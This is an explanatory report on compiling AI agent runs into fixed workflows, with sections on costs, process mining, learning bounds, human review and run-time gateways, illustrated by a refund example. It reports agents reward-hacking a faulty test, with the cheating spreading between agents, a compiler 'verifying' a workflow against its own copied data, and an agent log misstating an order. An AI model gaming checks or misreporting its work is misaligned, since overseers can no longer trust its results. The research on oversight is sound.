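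The compiler received the traces, a specification of the format and a copy of the apps containing only the traced cases, but no description of the task. It wrote a workflow, ran it and repaired it until the final state matched the traces. Early attempts showed what traces leave out about the surrounding system. One compilation rebuilt the musicians from the traces as its own data, then "verified" the workflow against that copy. Another made every change correctly but never marked the task as complete. Three compilations of the same traces each expected different inputs. The researchers had to add general instructions on all three points.

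### Where the savings come from

García-Carrasco and colleagues compared four setups on the same 30 new cases to find out why their workflows cost so much less than the agent:

| Setup | Solved | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| agent | 29 of 30 | $0.002644 |
| all traces in one prompt, from which a model writes a program for each case | 30 of 30 | $0.008056 |
| compiled workflow, large model for decisions | 30 of 30 | $0.000132 |
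| compiled workflow, small decision model | 30 of 30 | $0.000019 |

The traces contained enough information for a model to solve every case in one reply, but rereading them cost three times as much as running the agent. A compiled workflow cost a twentieth as much as the agent, even when a large model answered the questions in it. Most of the saving therefore comes from not repeatedly sending the history to a model, and much less comes from using a small model.

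The break-even points of 31 to 50 runs account for the traces and one successful compilation, but not the early attempts that failed. Each kind of request had only 24 to 27 distinct cases, so none of the workflows would have broken even if each case had come up only once. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one compiler on one benchmark.

Other measurements give lower break-even points, though for different kinds of agent. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, studied agents that work through screenshots, which makes each run expensive. The compiled programs broke even after 1.4 to 15.5 uses, or 4.4 to 18.7 with the three source runs included. But only 11 of 20 attempts produced a program that passed its checks, or about 0.8 failed attempts for each working program. For one of the models, a failed attempt typically used 6.6 times as much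 text as a successful one, although the failures were on different tasks. A company that budgets only for successful compilations could therefore badly underestimate the cost.

Ni and colleagues found that the savings from reusing a workflow offset the resources used to compile it after 1.1 to 1.5 reuses, but each reuse repeated the same request. Before reusing a workflow, their system, SkillCache, checks that every value passed between programs has exactly one source, which runs before any program that needs the value. It then checks that each program is valid code and replays the whole sequence in a fresh environment. If the compiler can't fix the programs in three attempts, SkillCache uses a written procedure instead. These checks would catch a refund step with no source for the amount, but not one that takes the amount from the customer's message and happens to get the right answer.

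### Choosing where to call the model

*FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) classifies model calls by their position in a program. Input calls turn the request into usable data, such as finding the order number in a message. Computation calls make judgements that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a photo shows damage. Output calls put the result into words. A refund workflow might need all three, but only the computation call would affect whether the customer gets the money.

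FlashScript is a set of instructions for a coding agent that writes the program. The instructions include three ways to reduce model calls. The program can reuse a stored answer when a check shows that it still applies, replace a judgement with a rule, or combine several independent questions into one call.

Sabouri and colleagues tested the programs on 120 data-analysis tasks from WorkBench, a benchmark of office work. The tasks came from 12 request templates, such as plotting a measure if it had fallen by more than a given percentage. The comparison agents used the same model, and one also had written instructions derived from an earlier run.

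| Measure | Agent | Agent with instructions | FlashScript program |
|---|---|---|---|
| average accuracy | 89% | 97% | 100% |
| correct in all three runs | 79% | 96% | 100% |
| same tool calls as in its first run | 72% | 97% | 100% |
| average time | 4.3 s | 4.4 s | 1.5 s |

The programs also used about one-seventieth as much input text and solved all 108 unseen tasks from the same templates. The gap widened when the researchers combined up to ten requests into one. The agent with instructions was right only about 23% of the time, while the programs stayed correct. With ten requests, the agent mixed up the instructions for different parts, adding some plots and leaving out others.

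These tasks have clear right answers, and the coding agent turned every computation call into a rule. The programs kept calls only for reading the request and writing the reply, averaging 1.5 calls per run. The results therefore support replacing calculations and routine choices with code. They don't show how well a program would handle a judgement that nobody can write as a rule, such as whether a damage claim is credible.

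Copying a successful run can also copy its mistakes. For one template, the example run compared totals when the request was for percentage growth. Both methods gave the same answer here, so the run passed the benchmark. The written instructions kept the shortcut, and the agent's accuracy on that template was 67% with them, against 87% without. The FlashScript program avoided the error because the coding agent also had the request template and caught the shortcut while planning.

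Programs written from the template alone were just as accurate as those written from the template and an example run. Adding the run mainly reduced the average number of model calls, from 1.8 to 1.5. Programs written from a run alone failed on some unseen cases. This suggests that a shop should give the compiler its written refund policy along with the log.

### Workflow memories leave the model in charge

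A workflow memory also extracts procedures from past runs, but it gives them to an agent as advice. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a model looks for common routines in earlier runs and replaces specific values with general names, such as "product name". The agent's prompt then includes these routines, but the model still chooses every action. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, adding the routines raised the success rate from 23.5% to 35.5%.

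Cho and colleagues also used their mined automata as workflow memories, which outperformed Agent Workflow Memory on all eight datasets in the comparison. Process discovery can thus improve an agent without replacing it, and an automaton too permissive to execute may still be useful as advice to the agent.

Wang and colleagues also turned the routines into functions that the agent could call, but the agent called them in only 18.5% of tasks. The functions ran fixed steps and couldn't read the page, so a flight-booking function might type "New York" and continue without choosing from the list of nearby airports that the website had opened. A compiled workflow has the same problem unless it includes a step that reads the options and selects one.

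SKILL-DISCO, by Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026), produces functions whose steps can depend on what happens during a run. It looks for patterns that recur across successful runs, including loops and branches, and has a model write a function for each. For example, two runs in which an agent searches different rooms for different objects can become one function that keeps searching until it finds the object. It tests the functions on separate tasks and discards those that still fail after several repair attempts.

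In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, these functions raised a code-writing agent's success rate from 96.3% to 99.3%. With the same five functions, a smaller model's success rate rose from 54.5% to 98.5%. When Guo and colleagues made functions from individual runs without combining similar ones, the library grew to 43 functions and the success rate fell to 53.0%. On WebArena, the success rate rose from 23.9% to 29.1%, but 21.5% of function calls still ended in an error and cost per task rose by 5.5%. The agent still reads its context and decides what to do at each turn, so the savings are much smaller than with a compiled workflow.

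An instruction in the refund agent's memory to check for fraud before paying doesn't guarantee the check, because the model may ignore it. The shop can enforce it with a function that makes both checks and then pays, but only if the agent can't also call the payment tool directly.

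## What a finite log can say about unseen cases

A compiled workflow will receive cases that are not in its log. A sequence missing from the log, such as the refund log's P–D pair, may be forbidden, rare or untried.

A failed run shows that something went wrong, but not which step was at fault or whether the shop forbids that order of steps. Cho and colleagues therefore treat both successful and failed runs as positive examples, meaning sequences that occurred.

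A case can also be missing from a short log without being rare. If 26% of customers make a certain kind of request, ten random runs will miss it about 5% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the ten refund runs don't rule out the possibility that a quarter of requests are of a kind missing from the log.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied whether a learner can identify a language, here a set of permitted sequences, from examples alone. The learner receives permitted sequences one at a time, in any order, and each appears eventually. After every example, it guesses the whole set. It succeeds if it eventually guesses correctly and never changes its guess after that. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. The languages that finite-state machines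 can describe form such a class.

As a simpler case, suppose the refund agent may repeat a failed fraud check, but the learner doesn't know how often. The limit may be any number of retries, or there may be no limit. So far, no run has had more than three. A learner that always guesses the highest number seen will end up right if there is a limit, but if there is none, it will keep raising its guess forever. A learner that switches to "no limit" can stay wrong forever, because if the true limit is three, no later run will contradict that guess.

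Gold's theorem is about exact identification in the worst case, and a learner can still succeed if it considers a narrower class of models. With five activities, a last-activity automaton has at most 30 arrows, five from the start and 25 between activities, so a learner that adds an arrow whenever it sees a new pair must eventually stop changing its model. Cho and colleagues rely on agents having a limited set of tools in this way, but they recover only which steps can be neighbours, not the procedure that produced the runs. Even a log with every legitimate refund sequence would give an automaton that accepts LPR, a refund without a fraud check.

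The theorem also does not apply if the learning algorithm is given examples of forbidden sequences. Two older algorithms for learning automata, RPNI and EDSM, are designed to use such examples, but Cho and colleagues ran both without them on the SWE-agent coding data. They also ran k-Tails, which merges two states only if the same next k steps can follow both.

| Method | States | Behaviour in unseen runs that it could follow |
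|---|---|---|
| EDSM | 1 | 100% |
| last-activity automaton | 25 | 99.9% |
| k-Tails, k = 2 | 333 | 97.1% |
| RPNI, stopped after two minutes | 59,510 | 64.6% |

Because there was no evidence against any merger, EDSM merged everything into a single state that accepts all sequences. RPNI kept almost every beginning of a run separate and could not follow much of what came next. Positive examples alone do not determine how much to merge between these extremes.

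### How many runs it takes to see every step

Gold's learner can't draw conclusions from how often a sequence occurs, because the examples may arrive in any order. If the runs are a random sample, frequency becomes informative, and Cho and colleagues use it to calculate how many runs are enough. Suppose the process has r possible arrows, and each appears in a random run with probability at least p. The probability that N independent runs all miss a particular arrow is at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). The probability of missing at least one of the r arrows is therefore at most r × e^(−pN). To keep this below a chosen risk d, the log needs

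N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/d)

For the SWE-agent data, they take r as 51, p as 0.01 and d as 0.05. This gives 100 × ln(1,020), or about 693 runs. Changing one number at a time has very different effects:

| Assumptions | Runs needed, approximately |
|---|---|
| 51 arrows, p = 0.01, d = 0.05 | 693 |
| twice as many arrows | 762 |
| a tenth of the risk of missing one | 923 |
| arrows ten times rarer | 6,928 |

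Rarity matters most because it is outside the logarithm. This is a problem for safety because dangerous cases are often rare, such as a stolen account or a payment system that reports an error after paying. A shop needs thousands of runs to see a one-in-a-thousand case, however simple the rest of the procedure is.

Seeing an arrow once may not be enough either. The proof covers the automaton before the last construction step, and that step deletes most arrows that occurred only once. Requiring every arrow to appear in at least two runs raises the number of runs needed from 693 to about 920. Learning the condition for taking a branch requires even more examples.

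The main difficulty is that nobody can read p from the log, because the log does not show how rare its missing arrows are. In the SWE-agent data, fitness on unseen runs reached 0.99 after 240 runs, but new rare commands kept appearing until about the 1,200th. Fitness counts events, so a command that one run in a thousand uses barely affects it. The early plateau in fitness is therefore weak evidence for Cho and colleagues' view that the bound is conservative. The commands that appeared late suggest that some steps were much rarer than one in a hundred and that 693 runs would have missed them.

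The bound also assumes independent runs. A thousand refunds from the week after a sale may include hardly any expired returns, because most of the customers bought at the same time. If each run came with nine near-copies, the shop would need about 6,930 runs to match 693 independent ones. Cho and colleagues measured a much smaller effect, an average increase of about 11%, which would mean roughly 770 runs here. But their data come from benchmarks, and a shop's log could be more repetitive.

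El Yadouni and Li point out a similar problem in their results. Their 15,775 dependencies come from travel dialogues that a program generated from templates, and the part of the data they used covers only 15 of the 60 templates for each group of domains. Dialogues from the same template share much of their structure, so the margins of error, which treat each dependency as an independent observation, are too narrow.

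### Testing on withheld runs

The usual test of generalisation is to mine a model from part of the log and replay the rest on it. On four datasets, Cho and colleagues found that their automaton's fitness on training and unseen runs differed by at most 0.003, even when they used only a tenth of the training data. Most unseen runs had an overall order of steps that never occurred in training, but the automaton could follow them because it requires only that each pair of neighbouring steps appeared in training.

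Automata mined from one language model's customer-service runs also followed 96% to 99% of other models' behaviour on the same tasks. The tools and instructions seem to shape the order of steps more than the choice of model does.

But EDSM's single state would pass both tests perfectly, so fitness on withheld runs has to be read together with precision. Fitness on withheld runs also can't reveal a branch missing from both parts of the log.

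The choice of which runs to withhold also matters. For the refund log, an analyst could remove one run at a time, mine a model from the other nine and check whether it accepts the missing run. A stricter test removes all runs with the same sequence together.

| Withheld | Inductive miner accepts | Last-activity automaton accepts |
|---|---|---|
| one run at a time | 10 of 10 runs | 8 of 10 runs |
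| one whole sequence at a time | 5 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs |

The automaton fails on the two declines because removing either one leaves a single arrow from the fraud check to a decline, which the filter deletes. The inductive miner needs only one example of a decline, so it passes the easier test. In the stricter test, it can reconstruct LPFR from the other two sequences. Without the LFPR runs, its model always puts the policy check first, and without the LPFD runs, its model has no way to decline.

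The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next run will follow a new sequence, and it requires no mining. The probability is roughly the share of runs whose sequence occurred exactly once. Cho and colleagues report that share as 82% for SWE-agent and 3.8% for the web tasks in WebArena. Even a list of the sequences from all 2,000 SWE-agent runs would therefore be nearly useless as a workflow for that agent. The estimate depends on the labels and is unreliable for small logs such as the ten refund runs, for which it gives zero.

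When El Yadouni and Li withheld one run of the money request at a time, the workflow failed only when the withheld run was the one that had used the phone's contacts. Its score of 15 out of 21 checks therefore mainly measures whether each branch had a second example, and is little evidence of how well the compiler would do on other tasks.

### Workflows fitted to too few runs

A compiler can also treat accidental details of a few runs as part of the procedure. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested this by giving their compiler different numbers of traces and running each resulting workflow on ten new cases.

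| Task | 1 trace | 3 traces | 5 traces | 10 traces | All traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| follow musicians | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| move an alarm | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| delete songs | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The single trace given to the compiler contained one type of alarm, moved in one direction, and the compiler built both details into the workflow. The comparison of release years was fixed in the same way in the song workflow. Nothing in a single run shows that these details can change. The failures were partial, and the two workflows still passed 59 (74%) and 54 (68%) of their 80 individual checks. A team that looked only at these percentages would miss that most of the requests had failed.

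These results don't show that three traces are generally enough. The new cases repeated instructions from the full set of traces. The alarm and song tasks each had only six distinct instructions, which differed in a few words or numbers. Three traces can contain at most three of them, so the workflows may have handled some instructions that their own traces lacked, but all six followed the same template. García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of instructions, and note that if requests varied in a way that the first three traces didn't show, the workflow could keep failing even with ten traces. Ten successes out of ten are also compatible with a true success rate of only 74%.

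In five of the 12 workflows that it built from limited samples, the compiler allowed for variation by having a language model read a value from the request, such as the cut-off year for deleting songs. All 50 test runs of these workflows succeeded. The workflows that failed instead used code fitted to the wording of the single trace they were built from. When there are few traces, leaving a decision to a model can thus protect against overfitting, but it adds a model call to each run.

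Sabouri and colleagues found the same problem in programs written from a single run without the request template. The template marks the parts of a request that can change, such as whether a measure must be "higher or lower" than on a given date. A run in which the measure fell does not show that the program should also handle a rise.

Programs written from a run alone solved every request that had produced those runs. Their results suggest an accuracy of about 89% on unseen requests and 53% on prompts that combined several requests, compared with 100% for programs whose author had the template. The run-only programs also made the fewest model calls, at 1.3 per run, so a low number of calls can be a sign that a workflow is too specific.

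The instructions to the coding agent also affected accuracy. When the researchers first asked only for a program, accuracy was 96% with the template and 88% with the run, and the programs failed on reworded requests and unusual cases. The perfect scores came after the researchers told the agent to plan first, turn judgements into rules and decide where each model call belonged. However, the unseen requests came from the same 12 templates, so the experiment does not measure how the programs handle a new kind of request.

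### Filling the gaps

The shop can create varied test cases instead of waiting for customers to supply them. Twelve cases would cover every combination of return day (29, 30 or 31), fraud risk (low or high) and item price (cheap or expensive). If every arrow appeared in at least one in five test runs, the coverage bound for 51 arrows would fall from 693 runs to about 35. Frequencies in such a log would no longer reflect real demand, so filtering out rare behaviour would be misleading. The test cases also cover only the situations their designers thought of.

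Deliberate exploration can show whether a route the agent did not take would have worked. The money request seemed to need both address books until El Yadouni and Li ran it with one at a time. A shop could run similar experiments on a test copy of its payment system. These tests would show what the software can do but not what the shop allows, since the test system may well pay a refund without a fraud check.

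A written specification can prohibit behavior. The rule "never pay before the fraud check" excludes LPR, which no number of correct runs can do alone. A stated limit of 30 days also defines when the return period ends, which the refund log did not. But specifications can also have gaps, and they may not match what employees do.

The workflow can decline to act in cases that neither the log nor the specification covers, as it did in the money request when it could not find the recipient. The benchmark counted this as six failed checks, and might have done the same if the workflow had requested money from the wrong person. Reporting correct, wrong and declined cases separately would be more informative. Here, two cases were correct, none were wrong and one was declined.

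Abstention reduces the savings, but not necessarily by much. García-Carrasco and colleagues found that the workflow costs about one forty-sixth as much as the agent on the alarm task. If it passed one request in ten to the agent, the average cost would still be about an eighth of the agent's.

The workflow must also detect when it has reached a case the log doesn't cover. An empty search result is an obvious sign. But a refund workflow that had learned a limit of 32.5 days would pay a refund requested on day 31 without getting any such sign.

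## Human review and approval of a mined workflow

Someone who knows the shop's policy could find the 32.5-day limit in a minute by reading the branch condition. They couldn't check an agent's decision about day 31 this way, because the agent doesn't make it until a customer asks. A reviewer has to establish four things before the refund workflow runs.

| What the reviewer must establish | Example question | Where to find the answer |
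|---|---|---|
| the steps are permitted | may the shop use fraud scores to decide on refunds? | company policy and privacy law |
| the branch conditions are right | does the 30-day limit run from purchase or delivery? | the returns policy |
| irreversible actions have a gate | can any path reach the payment without both checks, and who approves large amounts? | the workflow and the payment rules |
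| exceptions have an exit | where does the case go if the fraud service doesn't respond? | the workflow and the staff who would take over |

The ten traces appear nowhere in the last column. They can suggest what to ask, but they show only what the agent did.

### Descriptive and normative models

*Can conformance checking monitor process compliance?* (Grohs, Klessascheck and colleagues, 2026) points out that discovery algorithms produce descriptive models, which represent what happened, but conformance checking for compliance needs a normative model, which represents what should happen. If the refund agent had always paid before the fraud check, the model mined from its log would have had the same order, and every run would have had a fitness of 1 against it. A mined model becomes normative only when somebody with the authority to approve it does so.

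Even a model written to prescribe how work should be done may not match the rules. Grohs and colleagues describe two kinds of mismatch. A model overspecifies when it forbids something the rules allow, such as checking for fraud before checking the policy. It underspecifies when it can't express a rule at all. Their example is data protection law, which a company may break through the way it stores data across many runs, even if no single run breaks a rule. Similarly, if the shop allowed each customer three refunds a year, a fourth refund could follow the workflow and still break the limit. The reviewer therefore needs the text of the rules as well as the diagram.

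A log can contain faulty habits that look correct. For example, Sabouri and colleagues found a shortcut in a recorded run that compared totals instead of percentage growth. If one measure rises from 100 to 120 and another from 10 to 15, the first has the larger total, but the second grew faster, by 50% against 20%. Replaying the recorded run would not have revealed the error, because both comparisons gave the same answer there. The coding agent caught it with the help of the request template.

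Bad habits can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, or passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade code written to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which software labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

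A company that mined only the accepted runs from such a team would get a log of almost entirely cheats, because honest solutions failed the faulty test. Filtering out rare behaviour would not help, since cheating had become the norm. Reading the code worked much better than trusting the label. When Vaid had an AI reviewer examine the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats.

The rates may not apply to other agents or tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But any log whose success label measures the wrong thing can mislead in the same way. If the shop counted a refund as successful whenever the customer stopped complaining, the log would record the agent's overly generous refunds as successes.

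### A workflow that verified itself

A compiler's own tests can be just as misleading. García-Carrasco and colleagues' compiler tested a workflow against its own copy of the musicians in the traces and reported the workflow as verified "because the copy agreed with itself".

A refund workflow could take its fraud scores from a stored table of the scores in the ten runs. It would reproduce every run but have no score for a new customer. The automatic validator would not detect this, because it checks only the form of the graph. García-Carrasco and colleagues added a rule that a workflow may read or change the system only through its operations, and that the values those operations return must come from the system.

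A reviewer should check what the tests ran against, as well as whether they passed. A more convincing test would use an environment the compiler can't alter and include customers who don't appear in the traces.

### How large a workflow people can read

Most research on reading process models concerns diagrams for managers, but it gives some idea of how much a reviewer can take in. In *A User Evaluation of Automated Process Discovery Algorithms*, Maggi, Marrella and colleagues (2018) mined a log of 5,551 cases from a software company. All eight algorithms they tried produced tangled diagrams, the largest with 145 nodes. They then kept only behaviour shared by at least nine cases, and asked 18 people who worked in the process to rate three of the new diagrams from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy).

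| Algorithm | Nodes | Understanding the diagram | Following one path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary Tree Miner | 84 | 3.28 | 3.61 |
| Structured Miner | 33 | 4.72 | 5.11 |
| Inductive Miner | 28 | 4.72 | 5.39 |

The ratings measure how easy the diagrams seemed, not whether people read them correctly. The filter made the diagrams more readable by removing rare routes, which may be the ones a reviewer most needs to see. A small diagram is not necessarily a good one. The researchers left the smallest diagram, which had 15 nodes, out of the survey because it was a flower model that allowed any behaviour.

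Larger models also tend to contain more mistakes. Mendling, Neumann and van der Aalst, in *Understanding the Occurrence of Errors in Process Models based on Metrics*, examined 2,003 diagrams drawn by practitioners and found formal errors, such as points where a case gets stuck, in 10.7% of them. Diagrams with errors averaged 43 nodes, compared with 18 for those without. Among diagrams with at least 48 nodes, more than half had errors. The people who drew the diagrams made these mistakes, so the results are weak evidence of how many errors a reader would overlook. Software can find this kind of error, and the inductive miner can't produce it.

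*Seven Process Modeling Guidelines (7PMG)* (Mendling, Reijers and van der Aalst, 2009) advises splitting any model with more than 50 elements. It also recommends few connections per element, a matching join for every split, and labels with a verb and an object, such as "check policy". *Towards thresholds of control flow* (2011) rates diagrams by their branching nodes. A very easily understandable diagram has at most six exclusive choices and at most one branching node of each other type. A diagram with 46 exclusive choices and 21 other branching nodes is rated very difficult.

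The three main workflows of García-Carrasco and colleagues have 13, 16 and 20 nodes, well below these limits. But the reviewer also has to read the function that each code-running node refers to. An error in the song workflow's code that swapped "before 2021" with "in or before 2021" would make the workflow delete the wrong songs without changing its diagram.

The compiler also doesn't always produce the same workflow. García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled each set of traces three times:

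| Task | Nodes in the three workflows | Solved by each workflow |
|---|---|---|
| follow musicians | 20, 15, 19 | 10 of 10 new cases |
| delete songs | 13, 15, 13 | 10 of 10 new cases |

Recompiling a workflow can change how it works without changing its size. The main song workflow and one of its recompilations both have 13 nodes, but the first uses code to read the comparison and the second uses a model. Approval should therefore apply to one exact version of the graph and its code, and a recompiled workflow needs a new review even if the traces haven't changed. Differences between versions can also help the reviewer, because they may reveal choices that the traces left open.

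Software can do some of the checking. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a tool that checks workflow graphs for structural defects and policy violations before they run. Such a tool could confirm that every path to the payment in the refund workflow passes through both checks, which is tedious for a person to verify in a large graph. The test set for Agentproof consisted of 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes, designed to include typical defects, so it can show which faults the tool detects but not how common they are in practice. A person still has to decide which rules the tool should check.

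### Promotion by track record

Malik's system for Microsoft's Azure network relies mainly on past performance to decide when a procedure needs less supervision. It has three execution types:

| Type | How it works | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| agent-orchestrated | an agent investigates freely, but a person must approve any change to the network | about 50% |
| hybrid | the steps are fixed, and a model only interprets, classifies or summarises | about 90% |
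| deterministic | code does everything | 100% |

An agent always handles a new kind of incident first. The system can then promote the procedure twice if it meets these default criteria, and moves it back if it later fails.

| Criterion | Agent to hybrid | Hybrid to deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| successful runs | at least 10 | at least 50 |
| consistency | at least 90% of runs take the same actions in the same order | the model's classifications are at least 99% consistent |
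| tests | all tests generated from successful runs pass | the full test suite passes without the model |
| further conditions | no safety violations and no recent human override | the rules cover all observed variation in the input |
| human review | not listed | a person reviews the logic |

The refund log has enough runs for the first promotion but fails the consistency criterion. Its most common sequence, LPFR, accounts for only half the runs. Even if the order of the checks didn't matter, refunds would make up only 80% of runs. A procedure with a real branch may never meet the criterion, even if the agent handles both outcomes well, unless the company counts each branch separately.

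The criteria require human review only for the second promotion, but a hybrid procedure can already act after the first. According to Malik, the first promotion replaces human approval, as the main protection against damage, with automatic checks that each action has the right format. A $400 refund for a $40 pair of shoes would pass these checks. The tests come from successful runs, so they may also preserve a mistake those runs share, like the comparison of totals. For irreversible actions, a shop would do better to require human review before the first promotion.

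As noted in the first section, about 45% of this system's executions were deterministic after eight months and agent cost per incident fell by more than 70%, but there was no controlled comparison. Malik also reports that the rate of unnecessary repairs stayed below 5% and that customers saw no impact. The repair figure covers all three types, so it can't show whether the promoted workflows made fewer mistakes than the agents they replaced.

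### What a run of successes proves

Ten or fifty successes sound reassuring, but they rule out less than one might expect. The calculation used earlier for kinds of request missing from a log also gives a 95% upper bound, p, on the failure rate after n independent runs without a failure:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per 1,000 cases at that rate |
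|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 776 |
| 10 | 26% | 259 |
| 50 | 6% | 58 |
| 299 | 1% | 10 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, but the runs alone don't show that. For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many runs.

The bound also applies separately to each branch. The refund log contains only two declines. Even if both were correct, the agent could be getting up to 78% of declines wrong. At the same rate, fifty runs through the whole workflow would include about ten declines, and the bound for that branch would still be 26% if all ten were correct.

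Malik's criteria require a number of successful runs, but these need not be consecutive. If some runs in between failed, the failure rate could be higher than the table shows. The calculation also assumes that the shop notices every failure. If it noticed only half of them, ten apparently clean runs would be compatible with a failure rate of 52%.

Running fixed code again on the same input adds no information because the result will be the same. Fifty refunds requested within a week of delivery would not show whether the code handles a request on day 31 correctly. A reviewer can find a mistake in that case by reading the condition, without waiting for a run.

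### Mistakes and fatigue among reviewers

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Flow, a tool that turns a completed agent run into an editable graph. To test whether it helps reviewers find errors, twenty regular users of agents reviewed runs that contained mistakes in either the user's prompt or the agent's work. They understood the runs better and found more of the errors with the graph than without it. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence, and some errors were not visible in the final output alone.

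*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from three studies with 12 participants each. In the first, participants worked with an agent on three web tasks, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended in a wrong result. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, although the browser showed that it had added only two.

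The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart and the most with a summary based on the task's specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said it was because the agent's process looked reasonable. The third study tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

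The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because the graph in Trace2Flow gave people something to check that they otherwise lacked, while the flowchart competed with other summaries. Both papers suggest that reviewers need more than a plausible diagram. A refund reviewer may approve "check policy" followed by "refund" because the order makes sense, without looking at the date limit between them. It would help to show each rule beside the condition that implements it, along with the compiler's evidence for where values such as the refund amount come from. However, both papers studied how people review single completed runs, which is only indirect evidence of how they would approve a procedure for thousands of future cases.

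Fatigue makes frequent approvals less reliable. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues already found the agent's records verbose and repetitive in a one-hour session. If an employee at the shop spent one minute reviewing each of 1,000 refunds a month, the work would take almost 17 hours, and the employee would approve nearly all of them. Someone who reviews the workflow once can pay more attention to each condition. The shop could then require individual approval only where a person's judgment can help, such as for refunds above $200 or claims with a high fraud score. This advantage shrinks if the compiler produces new versions every week and each needs review.

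### Who answers for an approved workflow

When a free agent wrongly pays a refund, it may be unclear whether the model, the prompt or the person who deployed it is at fault. An approved workflow makes the cause easier to trace, because the condition that led to the payment is in the code. But tracing the cause shows who is responsible only if the shop has decided in advance who approves what. Malik's criteria require human review but don't specify who should do it or who is responsible for mistakes.

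An engineer can confirm that the code compares the delivery date with the limit, but usually has no authority to set the limit. That authority belongs to the manager in charge of returns, who may not be able to read the code. It makes sense for the manager to approve the rules and the engineer to confirm that the workflow implements them. Each should sign only for the part they can judge, so that the record shows who checked what.

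The shop should record the exact version of the workflow, the policy it implements, the tests, the test environment, and any branches with too few examples. It should also name the person who will take the cases that leave the workflow. That person needs enough time and authority to decide those cases, or they may go unresolved.

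## Checking conformance at run time and handling exceptions

Once the shop has approved its refund model, software can execute the model, a gateway can stop a free agent that departs from it, or a monitor can report departures to a person.

| Use | Who chooses the next step | If a run departs from the model | If the model lacks a legitimate path |
|---|---|---|---|
| executing | the workflow software | this can't happen | the case goes to a fallback |
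| blocking | the agent | the gateway refuses the call | an honest customer's request may fail |
| reporting | the agent | a person gets an alert, perhaps after the payment | somebody wastes time on a false alarm |

Rules that are good enough for reporting can be too crude for blocking. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied general-purpose rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attempts to hijack agents through text planted in their data. The rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29%. A person could sort through those alerts, but a gateway with the same rules would have interrupted those legitimate runs.

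Of 1,931 successful attacks, the rules raised an alarm before the harmful call in 52%, only at that call in 18%, and not at all in 30%. A gateway could have stopped the attacks in the first two groups, but a person alerted only at the harmful call would have had no time to act.

### Judging a run that hasn't finished

The alignments described earlier compare a finished run with the model, so they give misleading scores for a run in progress. An agent halfway through a correct refund has done LP and has two steps left. Scored as a complete run, LP gets a fitness of 1 − 2/(2 + 4), or 0.67. That is lower than the 0.86 for LPR, which pays the customer without a fraud check.

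*A Framework for Efficient Memory Utilization in Online Conformance Checking* (2021) therefore recommends prefix-alignments for running cases. A prefix-alignment compares the events so far with the beginning of a sequence that the model allows, so steps that may still come add nothing to the alignment cost. Under this method, LP has an alignment cost of 0 and LPR has a cost of 1.

Many online methods only approximate this comparison to save time, and may report deviations that aren't there. *Scalable Online Conformance Checking Using Incremental Prefix-Alignment Computation* (Schuster and Kolhof, 2021) presents a method that avoids these false deviations by computing exact results. When an event arrives, the method first tests whether the event fits directly onto the previous alignment. If so, no search is needed. Otherwise, the method continues the earlier search instead of starting again.

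Even an exact cost has the same weakness as the fitness score. A second policy check also has a cost of 1, so a gateway can't use the number to decide whether to refuse the payment.

### Rules that can refuse a payment

A rule about the payment itself can. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, "no refund before a fraud check" becomes:

(¬R U F) ∨ G ¬R

The symbol ¬ means "not", U "until", ∨ "or" and G "always". The formula requires that either no refund happens until a fraud check happens, or no refund ever happens.

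For a run in progress, true and false are not enough. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, use four verdicts. A rule is satisfied or violated at the moment, and that verdict is either temporary, because later steps could change it, or permanent. Two refund rules show the difference:

| Steps so far | No refund before a fraud check | Every request ends in a refund or a decline |
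|---|---|---|
| L | temporarily satisfied | temporarily violated |
| LP | temporarily satisfied | temporarily violated |
| LPF | permanently satisfied | temporarily violated |
| LPFR | permanently satisfied | permanently satisfied |
| LPR | permanently violated | permanently satisfied |

The gateway adds the agent's proposed call to the steps so far and evaluates the rules before the call takes effect. If the call would permanently violate a rule, the gateway refuses it. For example, if an agent has done LP and then proposes a refund, the gateway refuses the refund and no money is paid out. The gateway allows a call that leaves a rule temporarily violated, because the missing step may still come. The temporary violation becomes a real one only if the run ends in that state.

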